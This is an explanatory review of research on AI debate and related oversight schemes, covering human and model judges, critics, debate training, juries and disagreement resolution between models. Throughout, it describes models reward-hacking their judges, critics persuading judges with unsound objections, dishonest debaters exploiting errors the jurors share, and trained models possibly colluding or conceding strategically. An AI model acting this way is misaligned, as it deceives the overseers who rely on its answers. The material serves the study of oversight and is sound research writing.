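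Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar subjects, because a future judge will often have to rule on things she knows little about. Few people have a settled view on mirror-image molecules, though they may have strong opinions about a pandemic they lived through. The results therefore apply to people with weak beliefs, and don't show that a debate would change someone's view on a question she has argued about for years.

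A judge may also have an opinion about the AI system itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 192 people hard multiple-choice questions and let them chat with a GPT-3.5 model about the answers. Half also saw a short argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time, people who could only chat with it 69%, and people who also saw the arguments 73%. On average, people would have done at least as well by accepting the model's answers.

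This is a harder comparison than consultancy, and debate experiments rarely include it. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They suspect that many of them answered the factual questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy works when people know some things the model doesn't, but provides no real oversight once the model knows more about everything.

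In one study's main experiment, people could check a model's answers online over several weeks. They became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong, so time and access to sources weren't enough to prevent misplaced confidence. The experiment didn't use debates, so it can't show whether an opponent would have reduced this effect.

### Language models as judges

Human judges are too slow and expensive to rate the millions of answers that training requires, so developers would like weaker models to do much of the judging. Carro and colleagues had several models judge the same debates. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers did nothing to influence their beliefs.

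| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly with debate. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though the drop narrowly missed significance at the usual 0.05 level. It did no better with consultancy, where its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. The accuracy of Gemma, a small model, fell to no better than chance.

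Most of these models already knew the facts, so they had little to learn from the debate and it could confuse them. To test judges with something to learn, the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. For Claude Sonnet 4, debate raised accuracy from 91% to 93% when the model held the true belief, but lowered it from 13% to 8% when it held the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy rose from 4% to 20% when it started with the false belief.

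These last figures are hard to interpret because the instructions required a model to answer from its assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it good enough reasons. A model may have kept its false belief because the argument didn't persuade it or because it was following the first instruction. The results without assigned beliefs are easier to interpret.

#### When a critic helps a weaker judge

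Elasky and colleagues offer a more specific explanation of why debate helps some model judges and not others. They used programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require working out the rule behind coloured grids. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and both gave reasons. A weaker judge model, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was correct.

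The judge's score is *macro-F1*, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly even if most solutions are correct. The table shows how much higher the judge scored with debate than with open consultancy.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
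| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the other two differences aren't. A simpler prompt cut the third gain to 7.3 points, so the size of a gain can depend on the wording of the instructions.

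Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when two things were true:

- the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones;
- the judge checked the critic's objections, for example by running through a suggested counterexample, and didn't just repeat them.

In the last two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked less itself once it had a critic. Five pairings are too few to separate these conditions from general ability, since the three pairings that gained were also the most capable. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update that added mathematics problems, says more simply that the judge has to be above a certain level of ability for debate to help.

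These results are the best evidence so far that debate can help a judge who already has all the information. When debate helped, the judge's rate of approving wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, without the judge rejecting many more correct ones. Approving a wrong solution during training teaches a system to produce more like it.

The results also cast doubt on the value of a long exchange. Judges did just as well when the researchers removed the rebuttals and kept only the critic's opening statement. For problems like these, one good objection seems to provide nearly all the benefit. In the 2018 proposal, by contrast, the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until they reach a point the judge can check.

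### Debate as a training signal

Most of these experiments used fixed debaters, whereas the original proposal was to train them. A system trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to solve problems better, but it may also learn which mistakes the judge overlooks. Researchers call the second outcome *reward hacking*. Debate might prevent it, because the opponent is rewarded for pointing out what the judge has missed.

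Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate the story questions and found that judges became more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). An earlier attempt by another researcher had found no significant gain. In 2026 several teams studied the quality of the answers instead of the judge's accuracy, since good answers are what developers would want from a trained system.

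Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained a model through debate on competition mathematics. One copy proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged it. The proposer became more accurate than a model trained by consultancy, though less accurate than one trained directly on the right answers. But the judge got worse and increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to persuade it with unsound objections.

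Wells and colleagues suggest that the proposer could still learn from such a judge because a good solution gave it the best chance of approval, even when approval had become unlikely. They are cautious about the result, which comes from one training run per method, and say they put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with harder problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and six votes for the solver gave it a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison where they trained the solver on them directly.

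| What the solver learned from | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain of two percentage points is small, but a larger difference appeared later in training. Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to give answers the judge would reward even when they were wrong. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge remained about as reliable as before. This stability may matter more in practice than peak accuracy, because developers would use the method on questions whose answers they don't know, so they couldn't tell when to stop training.

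Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but learned to ignore the instruction because correct solutions won more often. They call this a mild test, since a prompt instruction is easier to override than dishonesty learned in training.

The two teams, whose experiments differed in several ways, got opposite results on whether debate protects the judge. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model Wells and colleagues trained could solve most of its problems beforehand. They also limited their own critic to between 50 and 150 words, which may explain part of the difference. In early trials without a limit, the critic soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that trained debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them, although a short limit can also keep an honest critic from explaining a subtle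 mistake.

It is also unclear whether both sides need training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, approximated training by generating many responses and keeping those the judge liked best. Improving the critic along with the solver gave no measurable advantage over improving the solver alone. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with critics that didn't learn did no better than the judge alone. Selecting among existing responses can't produce the new tricks that a solver may discover in real training, so a fixed critic might be adequate in the first experiment but fall behind in the second.

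All these training experiments used tasks whose answers a computer can check. Nobody has yet shown that debate training works for the open-ended questions where it is most needed, such as whether a research plan is sound.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge can make random mistakes or systematic ones. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, one of the authors of the 2018 proposal, argues that a safe procedure has to withstand both. Asking more people takes care of random mistakes. If three people are each right 59% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 63% of the time:

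0.59³ + 3 × 0.59² × 0.41 ≈ 0.63

Majority voting makes systematic mistakes more common. On a question that misleads most people, each person might be right only 40% of the time. A majority vote of three people would then be right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of seven 29%.

Debate can make a judge's systematic mistakes more dangerous, because the debaters choose which question the judge finally answers. A debater who knows where the judge goes wrong can exploit those mistakes even if the judge is accurate on average. In the debate about how many primes there are from 0 to 31, Alice lost when the judge saw that 27 is 3 × 9. If the judge had believed that 27 was prime, Alice could have put her error there and won, even if the judge was right about every other number.

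Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026) analyse this danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. They show that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argue that a jury could reduce the risk if its members were diverse enough not to make the same mistakes. They leave open how to choose the jurors, whether jurors should talk to each other, and how much weight to give their confidence.

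Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of jury. For the voting experiments, they sorted 216 of their existing judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. By majority vote, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. Both improvements have a corrected *p*-value of 0.028.

The 65.3% is the highest accuracy of any human condition, but it represents 47 groups out of 72, compared with 45 for the simple majority. A difference of two groups is far too small to show that weighting votes by confidence is better. Separate evidence does suggest that confidence is related to accuracy, since people who reported at least 85 out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time. The simple majority was about as accurate as the calculation for three independent people predicts, so most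 of its advantage over a single judge could come from cancelling random mistakes.

Discussing the debate in groups after reading it did not make the human jurors more accurate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The card-task groups did better, but anyone could recognise the solution to their problem once it was explained. Jurors who have all read the same debate about quantum computers may have no further evidence to offer each other.

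Discussion could make model jurors less accurate. Carro and colleagues formed panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, giving some a true general belief and others a false one. When three copies had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, largely because panels with a correct majority abandoned the right answer during discussion. In panels that didn't have to agree, the only juror with the true belief gave up a correct answer 26% of the time, while the only juror with the false belief adopted the correct answer 18% of the time.

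Diverse panels did better. When seven jurors were drawn from several models and each was assigned a personal background, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. This fits the argument of Voudouris and colleagues, but the researchers varied the models and backgrounds together, so they can't tell which change helped. They also didn't test voting in diverse panels. Increasing the number of jurors from three to seven made no reliable difference in any arrangement.

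None of these juries faced the attack that worries Voudouris and colleagues. The debaters in the experiment had to defend statements that the researchers had chosen, and they didn't know what the jurors believed. A trained debater that could choose which statements to defend would look for a mistake that most of the jurors share.

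## AI debaters that keep commitments and may concede

In standard AI debate, a debater loses if it gives up its answer, so one that has found a mistake most jurors share has no reason to correct it. A persuasion dialogue, by contrast, resolves a disagreement only when one party gives up its thesis or its doubt. In two studies from 2026, AI systems can do this. In one, language models argue under Prakken's rules and keep commitment stores. In the other, two models may change sides before a judge reads the result.

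### Language models under Prakken's rules

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, wanted to know whether a debater that sounds persuasive also argues well. On their platform, PERSUASIO, two speakers, people or models, debate in turns of at most five sentences. The first speaker makes a claim and the second argues against it. After each turn, a language model sorts every sentence into one of Prakken's six moves and updates the speaker's commitment store. The model compares meanings, so a reworded claim doesn't enter the store twice. A speaker loses by conceding the other's opening claim or retracting their own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person takes part, the debate is a draw.

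The team ran 192 debates on one British political topic, government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Models debated each other in 144 of them, a person debated a model in 36, and two people debated in 12. The people were 13 computer science students, who didn't know whether they faced a person or a model. The models were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three set-ups:

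- *alone*, where the model simply wrote its replies;
- *multi-agent*, where separate agents drafted replies for each permitted move and another agent picked the most persuasive;
- *multi-agent with retrieval*, which added examples from a database of political arguments.

With the students, this makes 22 debaters. Robinson and colleagues ranked them by their wins and draws, and also by how persuasive they seemed to readers. For the second ranking, they showed people recruited online two short excerpts from different debates and asked which of two speakers argued more persuasively. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs, which gave 9,702 judgements. Both rankings come from a standard statistical model that gives each debater *i* a strength θᵢ, so that the probability of *i* beating *j* is

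e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

The table gives each set-up's place among the 22 debaters, first with the readers and then by formal wins.

| Model | Alone | Multi-agent | Multi-agent with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3rd → 4th | 5th → 11th | 1st → 13th |
| Grok 3 | 9th → 12th | 4th → 3rd | 2nd → 14th |
| Mistral Medium | 8th → 2nd | 7th → 8th | 6th → 5th |

The readers ranked the nine set-ups in the top nine places. In the ranking by formal wins, the readers' two favourites came 13th and 14th, and a student they had ranked 15th came first.

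How persuasive a debater seemed was a poor guide to whether it would win. The two rankings put 88 of the 231 pairs of debaters in opposite orders, a normalised distance of 0.381, and a debater's place differed by 5.5 on average. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, and would disagree on 88 or fewer about 6% of the time by chance.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models dominate when readers judge the debates but fall sharply when ranked by formal wins under the rules, while people stay competitive. They overstate the results for formal wins. The models' average place fell only from 5th to 8th, while the students' average place was 14th and students filled the bottom eight places. Robinson and colleagues also write that people took six of the top ten places by formal wins, but their table lists five.

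### What a formal win measures

Robinson and colleagues call success under the rules "logical persuasiveness", but a speaker wins only when the other gives in, so the ranking partly measures stubbornness. The instructions may also have made the models more stubborn, because the agent that chose replies in the multi-agent set-ups was told that conceding and retracting are the least persuasive moves.

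The models also decided for themselves whether they had lost. Robinson and colleagues chose this design because people in an argument have to recognise defeat for themselves too, but they acknowledge that some models may be more willing to concede than others. The models also made errors in classifying moves, scoring only 0.60 to 0.62 on 60 test sentences, where 1 is perfect. Most errors came from confusing *why* with *question*, which doesn't decide a debate, but classification also determines whether a sentence counts as a concession.

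The choice of debaters also limits the findings. The researchers assigned the students their sides, so a student could concede a view he had never held, which wouldn't show that he had been persuaded. Some students also said they didn't know the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions. Mistral Medium never debated a person, so its second place is based only on debates with other models. All three models were more than a year old when the paper appeared in August 2026.

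The study's main limitation is that it can't show whether winners were right more often than losers, because its topic, the right amount of government intervention, has no known correct answer. It also has no comparison group that argued without commitment stores, so it can't show whether keeping a record improved the arguments.

### Whether models understand the dialogue they sustain

Letting a model decide when it has lost makes sense only if it can follow the argument. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) tested whether models can do this, using an educational dialogue game derived from Mackenzie's. When they first gave the rules to GPT-4 Turbo, it sometimes challenged everything its opponent said. The rules also gave too little guidance about conceding, so the researchers limited the number of questions and added rules for concession.

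They then collected 28 debates between a person and this model, 10 between a person and ordinary ChatGPT, and 13 between two models with the rules. People reported changing their minds in 11% of cases after debating the model with rules and in 3% after debating ChatGPT. The groups are too small for this difference to mean much.

Next, five professional annotators and four other language models assessed the debates. The models often found no supporting reasons where the annotators had found some. The annotators called 24% of the debates draws, but no model called more than 4% draws. The annotators often disagreed with each other about who had won, so a model's disagreement with them isn't strong evidence that the model was confused. But the models were also less consistent with their own scores. Annotators chose the side whose arguments they had scored higher as the winner 73% of the time,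 compared with 55% for the models.

De Wynter and Yuan conclude that a model can keep up a persuasive debate without showing that it understands the arguments. Models newer than those they tested may do better, but PERSUASIO used models of roughly the same generation and relied on them to detect when they had lost.

### Looking for the crux

The second study grew out of a technique for people. Sabien (2017), in *Double Crux*, describes a method taught by the Center for Applied Rationality, an American organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about a statement *A* look for another statement *B* such that

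- they disagree about *B* as well;
- the one who accepts *A* would give it up if *B* turned out to be false;
- the one who rejects *A* would accept it if *B* turned out to be true.

In Sabien's example, *A* is that pupils should wear school uniforms, and *B* is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. *B* is more concrete than *A*, so the two people can look for evidence about it. If *B* is still too vague, they repeat the process with *B* in place of *A*.

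Sabien points out that in an ordinary argument people try to guess what the other side's view rests on, and have an incentive to hide what their own rests on. Bob had to work out what George's socialism committed him to, but in a double crux George would tell him. This saves a lot of questioning, but it requires good faith, since someone who wanted to win could name a crux that didn't matter to him. The method was also still experimental, and Sabien labelled a later handbook version "preliminary/tentative".

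Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the idea to AI systems:

1. Two strong models answer a multiple-choice question separately. If they disagree, the discussion begins.
2. Each reads the other's answer and reasons, lists every point of conflict, and says who has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and restates its reasons and its confidence.
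4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, for up to five turns.
5. A weaker model acts as the judge. It reads the final answers and reasons and gives a verdict, and may reject an answer that both models accept.

Their crux is broader than Sabien's. It can be any disputed premise or step of reasoning, and the instructions don't require a model to identify which of these would change its position.

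One of their questions asked for the correct intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6, for 3 + 3. In a debate, GPT-4o appealed to 3 × 7 + 3, which also makes 24. Claude objected that this uses only three of the four numbers, but GPT-4o's role required it to keep defending 6 to the end. In disagreement resolution, it could have accepted the objection and changed its answer.

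If exactly one model starts with the right answer, the discussion can end with both models accepting the right answer, both accepting the wrong one (which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*), or the two still disagreeing, as they always do at the end of a debate.

### Why a weak judge should benefit

Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement resolution serves a sufficiently weak judge better than debate does, under certain conditions. Let *T* be the probability that the models agree on the right answer, *E* the probability that they agree on the error, and *N* the probability that they don't agree. Let *q* be the judge's chance of choosing correctly when they don't. If the judge accepts whatever the models agree on, her accuracy is about

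*T* + *qN*

In a debate *N* is 1, so her accuracy is just *q*. A very weak judge can only guess between the two answers, so *q* is about ½. Since *T*, *E* and *N* add up to 1, *T* + *N*/2 is greater than ½ exactly when *T* is greater than *E*. With such a judge, disagreement resolution is therefore more accurate than debate if the models agree on the truth more often than on the error.

The theorem guarantees this only if the models' confidence is well calibrated. The measure is β, the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose each model is always at least 50% confident in its answer. The squared difference for a wrong answer is then at least ¼, so each model is wrong at most 4β of the time, and both are right together at least 1 − 8β of the time. This exceeds one half if β is below 1/16.

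The published proof is flawed because it defines β by the model's confidence in the *correct* answer. By that definition, a model certain of the wrong answer would get a perfect score. The argument above avoids this problem by using confidence in the answer the model holds, which is also how Jiang and colleagues measured calibration in their experiments.

Even so, the guarantee doesn't cover those experiments. The four models' scores, averaged over all decisions to keep or switch answers, range from 0.24 to 0.27, far above 1/16. A model that always reported 50% confidence would have scored 0.25.

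### Better than debate, but not always better than one good model

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 620 expert-level questions that the two models in a pair had answered differently and only one had answered correctly. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B were the judges. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Source of the answer | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
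|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Judge, after separate arguments from each model | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Judge, after a debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge, after disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better model of the pair, with no judge | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average, and in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and question set. But debate was a weak baseline, since tossing a coin between the two answers would have been right half the time. On average, always taking the better model's answer would have worked slightly better than disagreement resolution. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judges did better when they just read separate arguments.

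In a second, fairer test, Jiang and colleagues removed questions until each model in a pair was right about half the time, so that trusting one model brought no advantage. Disagreement resolution then averaged 59% across the 12 combinations, and debate averaged 42%. This is good evidence that discussion moved the models towards the truth more often than away from it.

The judge contributed little. With GPT-4o-mini judging, the models agreed in 607 of 619 completed discussions, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of those. Since the judge was right only about 63% of the time, more than a third of the discussions must have ended with the models agreeing on a wrong answer. The results were worst when GPT-4o and Claude discussed questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest set. Claude began with the right answer 64% of the time, but after the discussion both judges were right less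 than 40% of the time.

The advantage over debate also depended on having a weak judge. For GPT-4o and Claude, the advantage averaged 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate did about 3 points better with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can learn from watching the models disagree.

### Models that concede too readily

A concession is evidence of truth only if models give up wrong answers more often than right ones. Jiang and colleagues report how often each model kept or changed its answer, and these rates follow from their figures:

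| Model | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o switched almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, so its concessions gave almost no information about whether it had been right. Kimi K2 was much better at switching only when it was wrong, which helps explain why its pair did better. The switching rates are per turn and combine all the questions, so they don't show whether a model conceded more sensibly on easier ones.

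Larger groups can have the opposite problem, when most members start with the same mistake and nobody corrects it. In Wu, Li and Li (2025), *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, teams of three or four models solved logic puzzles about players who always tell the truth, always lie, or may do either. The teams discussed one player at a time, after which each model could revise its answer. Models that began in a mistaken majority corrected themselves at rates ranging from 3.6% for a weak model to 34.4% for a strong one. Wu and colleagues think the weaker models deferred to the group. Those models may also have been unable to find the right answer, since they had started with the wrong one.

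Discussion still raised the models' average accuracy, from 35% to 77% on puzzles with four players and from 23% to 45% on puzzles with eight. Models rarely abandoned a mistaken majority, but the cases in which one did contributed most to a team's final accuracy.

Developers can prevent early agreement by telling models which side to take, as standard AI debate does. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of discussions among AI systems and found that assigning positions was a practical way to bring out counterarguments. They also found early evidence that a model's stubbornness or suggestibility can strongly affect whether a group converges. But most teams chose their designs by convention, without comparing alternatives, so the studies give little guidance on how easily a debater should be allowed to concede. Most teams also used copies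 of a single model, which are likely to make the same mistakes. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, copies of Claude that had to reach agreement often abandoned a correct majority answer.

### What a concession is worth to an honest and a dishonest debater

If both debaters are honest and can recognise a better argument, concessions let the judge skip the points one side has given up and concentrate on those still in dispute. A debater that must defend its first answer has to keep producing arguments for it, as GPT-4o did with the number puzzle, even if it would otherwise concede.

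Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason reliably, and say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to dishonest models. But disagreement resolution, their own method, seems more vulnerable. Debate rewards each model for exposing the other's lies until the debate ends. In disagreement resolution, once a dishonest model convinces its partner, nobody is left to object, and the judge in the experiment accepted nearly every agreement.

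Some tests put pressure on the models by telling one to seek agreement, or by having it send whichever of several messages its partner found most persuasive. Across these conditions, the judge was right on 84 to 90 of 126 questions, compared with 85 normally. This suggests some robustness to flattery and rhetoric, but no model in the tests had a reason to defend an answer it knew to be false.

Training could give it one. Suppose the winner of a debate scores 1 and the loser 0. A debater that knows its answer is wrong still wins with probability *w*, whenever the judge makes a mistake, so it has no reason to concede. Developers could offer it a smaller reward *c* for conceding, and it would accept if *c* were greater than *w*. But a debater with the right answer, which wins with probability *h*, would also concede if *c* were greater than *h*. The reward brings out only the honest concessions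 if

*w* < *c* < *h*

Any reward between 0.25 and 0.75 would work if the judge were right 75% of the time on either side. If the judge guesses, *w* and *h* are both ½ and no reward works. Rewarding concessions therefore can't replace a competent judge. It also requires debaters that can detect whether they are right, and GPT-4o's concessions suggest that it often couldn't.

The reward for conceding could also encourage collusion. If the other debater still scores 1 after a concession, the two score 1 + *c* in total, compared with 1 when the judge decides. Two copies of the same model could then raise their combined score by having one concede immediately, regardless of which side is right. Giving the other debater 1 − *c* would remove that gain.

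Jiang and colleagues didn't train their models, so these incentives didn't affect them. If developers trained two models this way and rewarded both whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, the easiest way to earn the reward would be to agree quickly on any answer that looked plausible.
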